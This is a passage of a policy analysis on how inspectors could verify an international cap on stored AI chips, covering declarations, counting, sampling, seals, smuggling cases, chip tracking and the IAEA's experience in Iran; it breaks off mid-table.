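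A company's stock of a single product can far exceed a cap by accident. For example, Nvidia reportedly held 700,000 H200 chips in late 2025, more than twice the illustrative limit of 300,000, and may have held 950,000 by March 2026. The stock could have grown further, because Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in mid-March that production would restart, according to IFP.

The public record accounts for only part of these chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending in October 2026, and had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s, though the true number may be lower. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments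 to China* (2026) says the revenue wasn't all from H200s. Together with the 600,000 in Hong Kong, these sales leave at least 260,000 of the 950,000 unexplained. Nvidia may have sold those elsewhere or in earlier quarters. It is also unclear who owns the chips in Hong Kong. If Chinese customers have already paid for them, they are no longer in Nvidia's inventory but are still in storage, which is another reason to count by location.

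An agreement would need to make an allowance, most obviously a grace period, for stock that exceeds the cap for reasons outside the owner's control. But by November 2026, large numbers of H200s had been waiting for about a year. A grace period long enough to cover them would also let a state hold an illegal reserve for a year while blaming customs delays.

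## How could inspectors check a declared inventory?

Inspectors would start from the state's list of what it has in storage, visit the places on it, count what is there, test a random sample, seal what they had checked, and return later to check again. Nuclear inspectors have worked like this for decades, and the method suits finished accelerators well. Dies and memory are harder to check, because inspectors can't tell how many should be in storage until they know how many were produced. Finding stock that a state has left off its list takes other methods.

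### What would a state declare?

Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues is a good model for the declaration. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would submit a register listing the location, type and quantity of its AI chips, any available serial numbers or other identifiers, and how the chips are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the agreement's technical body to approve the move. Inspectors could watch the transfer. In an emergency, the state could move the chips first and inspectors would check afterwards.

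Inspectors would need the transfer notices as much as the register, because a supply chain that delivers 100,000 accelerators a month would make about 300,000 between two updates, as many as the whole illustrative cap from the 18-month target allows. They can work out what a warehouse should contain on any day by adding notified arrivals to the last register and subtracting departures. However, the notice period could add to stocks. If manufacturers could give notice only once accelerators were finished, about 46,000 would always be waiting to ship at that production rate. Letting manufacturers give notice during final testing would avoid most of the wait.

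A stock cap would need a broader register than the draft's. The draft register applies to sets of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents, so it leaves out loose HBM stacks, and it is unclear whether bare dies would count. Negotiators would need to require an entry for every stored wafer and every tray of dies or stacks.

Governments don't have most of this information today. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that US export records show how many chips a company has shipped to a customer over time, but not how many the customer still has. US export rules also don't require most owners to keep inventory logs. Officials would have to build the register from companies' own databases, and 120 days might barely be enough time.

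### Access and counting

Avellar and Grunewald describe an inspection procedure for US export controls, and a treaty could use much the same one. Before the visit, the company sends inspectors its serial numbers, a floor plan or rack map, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will meet them. On site, the inspectors check the number of chips against the list, read the serial numbers of a random sample, take photographs marked with the time and place, and record any discrepancies.

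A recent American case suggests that inspectors should check the names of staff. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors who only read the stickers would have counted every replica as genuine. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors check credentials at the door, look for tampered labels and make sure the equipment works.

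A state could also try to have the same chips counted twice by moving them between warehouses overnight. The IAEA uses seals and cameras during a count to prevent this, and it can seal off material that its inspectors haven't yet measured. With chips, inspectors could arrive at all of a state's declared stores on the same day and stop transfers until they had finished counting.

### Do the records add up?

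Inspectors compare their count with a material balance, which is the opening stock plus production and receipts, minus shipments and verified scrap. Any difference between the two is unaccounted for. For example, a warehouse that starts the quarter with 100,000 accelerators, receives 30,000, ships 25,000 and sends 500 for witnessed destruction should hold 104,500. If inspectors count 104,380, then 120 are missing, and they can use serial numbers to identify which ones.

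In a plant that handles uranium as powder or gas, a small difference between the recorded and measured stock is normal because no measurement is exact. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 0.2 per cent for an enrichment plant and 25 per cent for a store of waste. Where the stock consists of separate, countable items, the difference should be zero, and the IAEA treats anything else as a sign of a problem. A warehouse of AI accelerators also holds countable items, so the same standard applies.

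A chip factory is harder to audit. Its dies can be counted, but only the factory's own tests show how many work. Suppose it processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 dies. If its true yield, the share of dies that work, is 72 per cent but it declares 70 per cent, it leaves 12,000 working dies undeclared each month.

| In one month | Declared | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dies on the wafers | 600,000 | 600,000 | 0 |
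| Working dies | 420,000 | 432,000 | 12,000 more than declared |
| Rejects | 180,000 | 168,000 | 12,000 fewer than declared |

The factory can set aside 12,000 working dies a month by reporting a false yield, and its records will still match its declared stock. If its store opens with 50,000 dies, and the factory records making 420,000 and ships 400,000, the records will show a closing stock of 70,000. Inspectors will count exactly 70,000, because the hidden dies were never recorded. Ordinary mistakes tend to cancel out over time, but a false yield adds to the hidden stock every month. After 25 months, the hidden stock would reach 300,000 dies.

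Two points of yield would be hard for outsiders to dispute, given that published estimates for SMIC's Ascend dies differ by 20 points.

Memory has the same weakness, and it is worse because losses compound with each layer in a stack. If each layer of an eight-layer stack bonds correctly 99 per cent of the time but the manufacturer declares 98.5 per cent, it can hide about 3,700 good stacks out of every 100,000 it assembles.

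### Wafer maps and witnessed scrap

Factories already keep records that would help inspectors check a declared inventory of dies. When a factory tests a wafer, the equipment produces a wafer map, a file showing which positions hold working dies. Inspectors could use these maps to identify each die by its wafer and position, and follow it into a package, storage or the scrap bin. They could also pick finished wafers at random and watch the factory retest them. The retest would have to use pass criteria agreed in advance, since a factory could otherwise set its tests so strictly that usable dies failed.

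Watching the scrap being destroyed gives inspectors a stronger check. In the example, the factory has declared 180,000 rejects but has only 168,000, so it would have to hand over 12,000 working dies or produce 12,000 convincing fakes. If rejects count towards the cap until inspectors have seen them destroyed, as recommended earlier, the state must account for all 600,000 dies as shipped, stored or destroyed, and it gains nothing by lying about yield.

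According to the IAEA's glossary, if scrap isn't verified, an operator can invent losses and discards of nuclear material to create any difference it wants in its accounts. Chip factories could do this with whole wafers as well as dies. If a factory reported 100 wafers broken in a month but kept them intact, it would gain about 4,300 working dies, so inspectors should collect broken wafers too.

Failed accelerators need the same treatment. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a certificate for each destruction and bans the salvage of components without permission, which would stop a state from secretly recovering HBM from broken units. Inspectors could also notice if a state reported too many failures. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a state with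 a million accelerators would lose about 4,500 a year and would need to explain a claim of 30,000. The evidence is thin because it comes from one fleet at one site, but the rate is far below the 2 to 5 per cent assumed earlier for spares. If that rate holds more widely, states need far fewer spares than those calculations suggest.

All of this depends on knowing how many wafers the factory processed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. That gives only an upper limit, and a factory running below capacity could make many undeclared wafers without exceeding it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines closer monitoring of advanced factories, with reports on chips and chipmaking machines, checks on the building's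 design, and instruments on the production line. An instrument that counted every wafer at one unavoidable step would give inspectors a starting figure independent of the factory's own records.

Inspectors could also compare what one site reports shipping with what the next reports receiving, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Wafers often go from a factory in one country to a packaging plant in another, so a state would need help from abroad to falsify these records unless it did all the work at home.

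### How many items must inspectors test?

Inspectors can check a random sample of the declared chips instead of examining every one closely. Suppose a state declares 100,000 accelerators but 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent, are missing. If inspectors pick a serial number at random from the register, there is a 99 per cent chance that the accelerator is there. The chance that 300 picked this way are all there is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, so checking 300 gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

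The IAEA uses a general formula for the number of checks:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

where N is the number of items declared, D the number missing or fake, and β the chance of failing to find any. With β at 5 per cent and N at 100,000, it gives these results:

| Missing or fake items | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | About 2,950 |
| 10 | About 25,900 |

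The number of checks depends mainly on the share of the stock that is missing, not on its size. Finding a 1 per cent shortfall in a stock of one million also takes about 300 checks. Smaller shortfalls take more checks to detect, so negotiators have to decide how large a loss would matter. A hidden 1,000 accelerators hardly matter if the concern is a state reaching a million. But by the earlier arithmetic, 160 H100s could complete the smallest prohibited training run in six months. If negotiators want to prevent that, 300 checks are far too few, and inspectors should count everything.

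Inspectors have to draw their sample from the register, because a sample drawn from the shelves would never include a missing box. They should also take a smaller sample from the shelves and look for those items in the register, to find chips that the state hadn't declared.

The formula assumes that checking a fake always exposes it. If a visual check exposes only half of the replicas, inspectors need about 600 checks instead of 300. If the replicas are good enough to pass every time, no number of visual checks will help. The IAEA therefore divides its sample between methods, some that can detect a nearly empty container and others that can detect one with only a little missing. For accelerators, inspectors could read the serial numbers on all 300 in the sample and run a full electrical test on some of them.

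Even honest records contain mistakes. If one entry in every 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 300 entries has about a one in four chance of including at least one error. Inspectors should therefore respond to a single mismatch by widening the count rather than accusing the country of cheating.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors follow a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction, confirming where each one is and who owns it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper check, in which officials choose a sample of serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby office. This works for export controls, where officials want to know whether a chip has left the country. It is weaker for a stock cap, because a state could keep chips in a secret store on its own territory and still deliver them on time.

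### How can inspectors tell a real chip from a fake?

Inspectors can quickly check an accelerator's serial number, then confirm the identity of the chip itself with a test while it is powered on. Each modern AI chip contains a unique secret cryptographic key. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip answers using its key, and the inspector compares the answer with the manufacturer's records. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the serial number first because the test takes more time and equipment.

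The test fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies this as the main security problem with having chips report their own location. An inspector in the room can guard against it by also running a demanding calculation on the chip, because a cheap device with a stolen key would be too slow to pass. The same calculation would confirm how many H100-equivalents the chip should count as. Trust in the manufacturer is harder to arrange. Chinese inspectors would have to rely on Nvidia's list of keys, and American inspectors on Huawei's, so both companies would need to deposit their lists before the inspections began.

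Loose HBM stacks can't run a program, so inspectors would have to rely on the manufacturer's test data, which could link a stack to a batch and production date. They would also have to repeat some electrical tests on a sample. It would be hard to make a fake stack with the expected capacity and speed for less than real memory costs.

Dies are the hardest items to identify. An inspector could compare a die's pattern with a reference image under a microscope and use electrical probes to test whether the die works. A teardown like those of Huawei's accelerators can reveal who made a die, but it destroys the chip. Dies are easier to identify while they are still on the wafer, because inspectors can read the wafer's identification number and compare the whole wafer with a map of its dies. An agreement could require states to keep dies on uncut wafers until shortly before packaging.

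### Seals, cameras and exits

Inspectors can avoid recounting the whole stock at every visit by sealing containers after checking them. A seal doesn't keep people out, but it shows whether someone has opened the container. If the seal is intact when inspectors return, they can assume that the contents haven't changed.

The IAEA's *Small device big effect* describes a simple copper and brass seal that the agency has used since the 1960s. Each seal has a number and unique markings, which inspectors record before attaching it. They later remove the seal and take it to headquarters to confirm that it is the original. The IAEA says inspectors can check a newer type on the spot with a reader that also logs who attached the seal, where and when. The agency also has electronic seals, which monitor a loop such as a fibre-optic cable and record every opening.

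Chips in long-term storage are well suited to sealing. If a sealed shipping container holds 1,000 accelerators, a stock of 100,000 needs 100 seals. Scher and colleagues cite a figure of more than 23,000 IAEA seals installed at nuclear facilities, so 100 is well within existing practice. Inspectors would still have to examine the container itself, since a thief could cut through the back wall and leave the seal untouched. Sealing is much less useful for spares that technicians need every week, and it can't work for parts moving through a factory.

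The time between visits should depend on how quickly a state could use what it removed. A state could turn stored dies and HBM into accelerators in one or two months. If inspectors came only once every 90 days, to match the register, a state could open a container the day after a visit and finish the accelerators before the next one. Electronic seals that report remotely would give a warning within hours or days, and the IAEA already uses some seals with this capability.

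Cameras can monitor places where people have to keep working. The IAEA operates more than 1,400 of them, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. Footage can't distinguish one chip from another, but it can show that nobody moved a pallet. Avellar and Grunewald warn that software can now replace a live feed with a convincing fake. They recommend placing each camera in view of another, asking staff to do something unscripted during a remote inspection, and adding laser scanners that detect movement around stored items. Someone faking the scene would then have to defeat several checks at once.

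Inspectors could also monitor a factory's exits. The INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles, is a precedent. For 13 years, inspectors could watch the perimeter and gates of certain former missile plants. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and sometimes X-ray it, but they couldn't enter the plant.

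A chip factory would need much stricter searches than a missile factory. Wafers usually travel in boxes of 25, so the 12,000 hidden dies in the example would fill about a dozen boxes, which would fit in one van. Inspectors would have to search cars and pedestrians, which missile inspectors could ignore. Exit monitoring might still catch regular shipments from a hidden die bank, but it would be a poor substitute for checking yields and scrap.

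### How much would inspectors learn?

A chip company has good reason to keep its yields, customer list and die images from a rival government. Yields show what its chips cost to make and how fast it could expand. The customer list may include an army or an intelligence agency, and a close image of a die reveals part of its design. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the trade-off between transparency and security and consider it the central political difficulty for some AI agreements.

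Disagreement over inspections has blocked arms control before. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Inspections could show whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, but they could also be used for spying. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

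Daley argues that a monitoring system should separate the answer inspectors need from everything else they might learn, and let the inspected state confirm what they collected and kept. He calls this filterability and doubts that anyone can achieve it completely. Information that seems harmless today may reveal more when a future AI system combines it with other sources. Even monthly totals of chip stocks would show when a new production line was struggling.

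Some protections would be easy to arrange. A company could replace customers' names with codes and let only the technical body hold the key. It could also give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its complete records and then reveal only the entries they picked, such as 300 wafer maps instead of 10,000. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that would no longer match the records if anyone altered an entry, so the company couldn't rewrite the others later without being detected.

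This would protect individual records but would still reveal the yield. Three hundred wafer maps cover 18,000 dies, enough to estimate the average yield to within about one percentage point. Witnessed destruction would also reveal it, because inspectors count the rejects. Mixing scrap from several products and months would make the yield harder to estimate but would slow the check.

Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, which could analyse secret data and release only the result. Their proposal is for monitoring AI computations, but the data centre could also check a factory's records. The company would submit its wafer maps and its shipping and scrap records, and inspectors would learn only whether the totals balanced. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the records matched real wafers.

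Military stocks would probably need special rules. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. It offers much less protection for the locations of chips, which other governments would need to know to disable the chips. A state that fears an attack could reasonably object to disclosing those locations.

Declaring finished accelerators by serial number, model name and address would reveal little about how a company makes chips. Negotiators could start with finished accelerators and add factories later, but until then a state could avoid inspection by keeping its reserve as dies and memory.

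### What could start now?

Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections established and highly effective, but costly. They rate remote video as less effective, and random return requests as new but possible within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise concludes that physical inspections and cameras could begin immediately if governments allowed access, while methods built into the chips need more work.

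Much of the current research would do little to help inspectors check stored chips. One promising method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a message from a server at a known place, but Avellar and Grunewald note that this works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. Inspectors will therefore depend on seals, cameras and visits to check warehouses, however good the new technology becomes.

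The table groups the tasks by how much development they seem to need. The entries for dies and HBM are judgements based on ordinary factory practice, because nobody appears to have tried these checks under a treaty.

| Stock | Could start now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Counting, serial numbers, seals, cameras | A powered test that rival states both trust |
| Wafers and dies | Counting wafers, witnessed destruction of scrap | Agreed retests, and a yield check that keeps the yield secret |
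| HBM stacks | Counting sealed trays, comparing shipments with receipts | A standard way to identify loose stacks |
| Work in process | Cameras, limits based on machines and floor area | Wafer counters on the production line that the factory can't alter |

Checking stocks is easier than checking what chips compute, because warehouse inspectors only need to know that the chips are there and switched off. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computations today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

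## How could an undeclared stock be found?

Counts and seals cover only the chips a state has registered. Unregistered chips are easiest to find when they are running. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators draws about 200 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues point out that this much power needs transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. They rate satellites as very useful for finding clusters of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents and of no use for clusters of 100. Accelerators stored in crates draw no power and give off no heat, so they look like other freight.

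Stored parts take up very little room. A carrier of 25 wafers, with 60 candidate dies on each and 70 per cent of them working, holds about 1,050 good dies, so 100 carriers hold about 105,000. A carrier is roughly a 40-centimetre cube, so all 100 would fit in a large van. Once packaged as H100s, those dies could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under five months. They would need 525,000 HBM stacks, each about 11 millimetres square and less than a millimetre thick. Without their protective trays, the stacks would fill less than 50 litres.

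A state that used its hidden stock would have to package the parts and power the accelerators, which might reveal the stock. But a state that had already announced its withdrawal might not care about being detected, and one that hadn't could run the accelerators in small groups. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. One reason is that better methods of distributed training will let many small sites train a model together.

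### The opening declaration

The opening declaration is the weakest point in the system. A material balance starts from the declared opening stock, so a chip left out of it never appears as a discrepancy. If a state owns 500,000 accelerators and declares 400,000, it can record every later arrival and shipment honestly and its accounts will still balance. Hiding chips before the agreement takes effect is also easier than diverting them afterward, because the state has the whole period of negotiation to move them and no seals, cameras or inspectors to get past.

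Scher and colleagues would register the largest clusters first. Those with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents would be registered on the first day, those with 100 by day 100, and those with 16 in the second year. They start with large clusters because these could reach a dangerous amount of training soonest and are the easiest to detect. The second reason doesn't apply to chips in boxes, so the largest hidden stock might be the last to be found.

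They also want states to gather intelligence on each other's computing clusters before the agreement takes effect. For a stock cap, that intelligence would also have to cover memory purchases, packaging plants and warehouses.

### Reconstructing past production

The best check on an opening declaration is an independent estimate of what the state probably has, made using several kinds of business and government records.

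| Records | What they provide | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer factories | Wafers made, by design and customer | Uncertain yields, buyers acting for someone else |
| HBM makers | Stacks shipped, by customer | Resale and breakage |
| Packaging plants | Accelerators assembled | Plants that nobody has declared |
| Customs | Shipments across borders | Smuggling and false descriptions |
| Chip and server sellers | The first buyer of each accelerator | Later sales |

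Inspectors would compare these records with one another. The number of good dies made, minus those packaged or scrapped, gives the die bank the country should hold. Memory gives a separate check on finished accelerators. If a country obtained five million HBM stacks and each accelerator takes five, it can't have assembled more than a million accelerators, however many dies it had. If it declares only 700,000, inspectors should ask where the other 1.5 million stacks are.

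Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server builders such as Dell and Lenovo. They argue that even classified government programmes probably obtained their chips through channels that inspectors could trace at some point. Their argument is most convincing when the records are held outside the country being inspected. TSMC and the South Korean memory makers have records of most parts in American accelerators and of the foreign parts in Chinese ones. But if an accelerator's dies and memory were both made in China, the Chinese government could alter every relevant record. Unaltered foreign records can also name the wrong owner, as TSMC's did when Huawei bought dies through Sophgo.

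For dies, the largest error would probably come from yield. Suppose a factory processed 10,000 wafers a month for three years, with 60 dies on each. That makes 21.6 million dies, good and bad. If inspectors can establish the average yield only to within two percentage points, their estimate of the good ones could be off by 432,000 in either direction. Inspectors can avoid this problem for future production by watching the factory destroy its rejects, but it will have thrown away most of its old rejects before they arrive. Saved wafer maps would narrow the error if nobody had edited them.

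Finished accelerators are easier to account for because they have serial numbers and known first buyers. But the total is so large that even a small percentage error could leave many chips unaccounted for. The next table applies three illustrative error rates to the earlier estimates of each country's share.

| Past supply, in H100-equivalents | 1 per cent error | 5 per cent error | 15 per cent error |
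|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million, roughly China's share | 20,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 14 million, roughly the United States' share | 140,000 | 700,000 | 2.1 million |

An error of 1 per cent might be possible where sales records, customs data and serial numbers all agree. An error of 15 per cent seems more realistic where much of the supply came through smugglers or from factories with disputed yields. For the United States, even a 1 per cent error is more than the 80,000 H100s that could be stored under a cap meant to delay a Grok 4-sized run by six months. Reconstruction could therefore rule out a hidden reserve of millions, but it couldn't show that a state was within a very low cap.

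### How well do governments track chips today?

Smuggling into China gives some idea of how well governments can track chips. Estimates of how many restricted accelerators have reached the country vary widely. Scher and colleagues suggest 100,000 to 1 million H100s. Epoch AI's range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and the difference of 1.3 million between its low and high ends is over four times the illustrative cap of 300,000. Inspectors should be able to produce narrower estimates, because they could see company records that outside analysts have no right to see.

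Researchers have traced far fewer chips than these estimates imply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the nonprofit C4ADS studied transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia processors moving along Southeast Asian trade routes. At the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000 given by Scher and colleagues, that is around 430 accelerators.

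C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. That is enough to buy nearly 150,000 H100s at the same price. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year over suspected diversion, which it denies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said his company had "counted every one" of the chips Megaspeed had deployed. Even if that count was accurate, it couldn't show where the chips went afterwards.

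Criminal cases suggest that large shipments can go unnoticed for some time. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, citing a House committee, describes two. In November 2025, US prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly sending chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. The second case, from March 2026, involves replica servers and chips that the committee valued at billions of dollars. If that valuation is right, the alleged scheme involved tens of thousands of accelerators. One of the accused was a co-founder of Super Micro, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

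The office of Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Those reports cover only networks that somebody found. A government would find it easier to hide its own stock than a smuggler would, because it controls the customs officers and police.

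### Why a chip in a box can't report its location

Location verification uses the same kind of coded exchange that identifies a chip during an inspection, except that a distant server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the key. Measurements from several servers narrow the area.

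A stored chip without power or a network connection can't respond to a remote check, and inspectors can't tell from the lack of a response whether the chip is in a declared warehouse, broken or on its way to a secret store. Bare dies can't respond either, and HBM stacks have no processor to run the check. Inspectors could still require the owner to produce any chip that stopped responding. That would catch chips taken out of data centres, but not chips that nobody had ever installed.

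Tracking accelerators already in use would require their owners to install new firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Scher and colleagues note that an owner could refuse the update and that current chips probably aren't secure against a determined state. They consider firmware tracking somewhat useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, but don't count on it for larger ones.

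The US Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop exported AI chips from being diverted to China. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could meet the requirements. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

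A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none that March, in a version that didn't require location tracking, according to ZDNet Korea. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which also accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site. The Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year to impose it. The bill was still not law at the start of December 2026. But *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) cites unnamed sources who said congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

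For a limit on stored chips, the audits would be more useful than the signals, because an auditor can inspect chips that are still in their boxes. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" visits needn't be random, so an owner could prepare for them. An international agreement would also need much wider coverage than the Act, which deals only with chips sent abroad. That leaves out chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is, and would also leave out Huawei's accelerators in China.

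Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, has similar limits. Customers install a program on their servers that sends operating data to Nvidia, including an estimated location. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the tool covers chips in operation, can't disable them, and was optional at launch. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it works with Hopper and later generations, but confirms a chip's identity cryptographically only for Blackwell and later. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong are Hoppers, so they would lack that check even after installation.

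On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. The tool then covered just over 100,000 processors, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. That is less than 2 per cent of the chips Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. Nvidia also plans physical checks at customers' sites after delivery, which could cover chips still in boxes. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply.

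### Challenge inspections and informants

An agreement could allow challenge inspections, in which one party demands a visit to an undeclared site at short notice. Scher and colleagues expect satellite images, electricity data and other intelligence to reveal suspicious sites, which inspectors would then visit. This should work well for data centres, since anyone inside one can see what it is. Aluminium smelters use a similar amount of power, so inspectors might visit every smelter in a country to check that none hides a data centre.

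There is no shortlist of likely sites for stored chips. If a country has 10,000 suitable warehouses and inspectors visit 100 at random, they have a 1 per cent chance of finding a single hidden store. Even with the right address, they could arrive too late, because a few people could load 100 wafer carriers into a van within hours. Challenge inspections would work better if satellites or local monitors watched the site from the moment of the request, and if inspectors could search vehicles that had left it.

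Inspectors would usually need a tip from somebody who knew about the stock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, and Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors, even for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents. They argue that a secret project needs many people, however carefully a state selects them. This argument is weaker for a stock, because a locked warehouse needs very few people, while a data centre needs researchers, technicians and cooling engineers.

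A hidden stock is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others.

| People who know | Chance of a report within one year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 100 | 63 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 500 | 99 per cent | Almost certain |

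The 1 per cent figure is invented, and it could be far lower in a country that punishes informants severely. Still, interviewers would probably learn more at factories than at warehouses. Falsifying a yield figure or concealing a missing shipment requires help from engineers and accountants, some of whom may later change jobs or move abroad.

Rewards could persuade more people to come forward. The US Senate has passed a bill offering informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected for illegal chip exports, along with protection from dismissal, according to Mangalorean. Protection from dismissal would be little help to someone reporting their own government, who would need a safe way out of the country. The US State Department offers $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear work, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with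 US war deadlocked*. Iran responded that the offer might tempt the IAEA's inspectors to spy for Washington. A treaty that paid informants would need to keep those payments separate from its inspectors, or states would have another reason to refuse inspections.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit agents and watch the black market, and they would probably provide many of the leads. But a government that demands an inspection based on secret evidence may have to choose between persuading the other parties and protecting its source. Sting operations, in which officials pose as buyers or sellers, work mainly within a government's own territory, because running one in another country violates that country's sovereignty.

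### How inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium

Inspectors can lose track of even a well-measured stock, as they did in Iran. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began attacking its nuclear sites. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. The full stock contained up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity" for one weapon.

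The inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, and the IAEA had decided to withdraw them all by the end of the month. A year later, the agency could give no information on the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts. During the three months covered by its June 2026 report, it had inspected only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. It didn't know the exact location of one enrichment plant that Iran had declared.

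The IAEA can't say how many centrifuges Iran has, because Iran closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors in February 2021. Under an agreement on chips, inspectors who lost access to factories would likewise lose the production figures they needed to estimate the stock, even if they could still visit every declared warehouse.

Satellites only partly made up for the missing inspections. In early 2026, the IAEA noticed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The agency couldn't tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying. It asked to visit, and Iran replied that the complex had been "subjected to illegal military attacks". Soon afterwards, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

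The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In mid-November, inspectors still couldn't verify the 440.9 kilograms of uranium or another 8,599.6 kilograms that was less enriched. The Business Times reports that Iran had ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances" and accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks.

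A state that expected an attack on its declared sites might leave some chips out of its opening declaration as insurance. An attack would also make the stock harder to count, since other governments might see which buildings had been destroyed but not know how many chips had been moved out beforehand. Uranium can leave particles that inspectors detect by wiping surfaces, but a stored die leaves no such trace. If inspectors lost access for six months to a country making 100,000 accelerators a month, there could be 600,000 more to find when they returned. They would also need a new opening declaration from the government that had shut them out.

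## What would happen to stock above the cap, and what would a cap cost?

Iran had to dilute enriched uranium above its cap or sell it abroad. A state with too many stored chips could install the excess in monitored data centres, sell it, destroy it while inspectors watched, or store it in another country. These options differ mainly in how soon the state could use the chips again after withdrawing from the agreement.

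The table assumes 300,000 finished accelerators above the cap, the earlier illustrative output of 100,000 a month, and an 11-month delay for idle factories.

| What happens to the excess | Time until the state has 300,000 accelerators again | What the time depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Installed in monitored data centres | None | Whether other governments disable the buildings |
| Sold abroad | Weeks, or never | Whether the buyer returns them |
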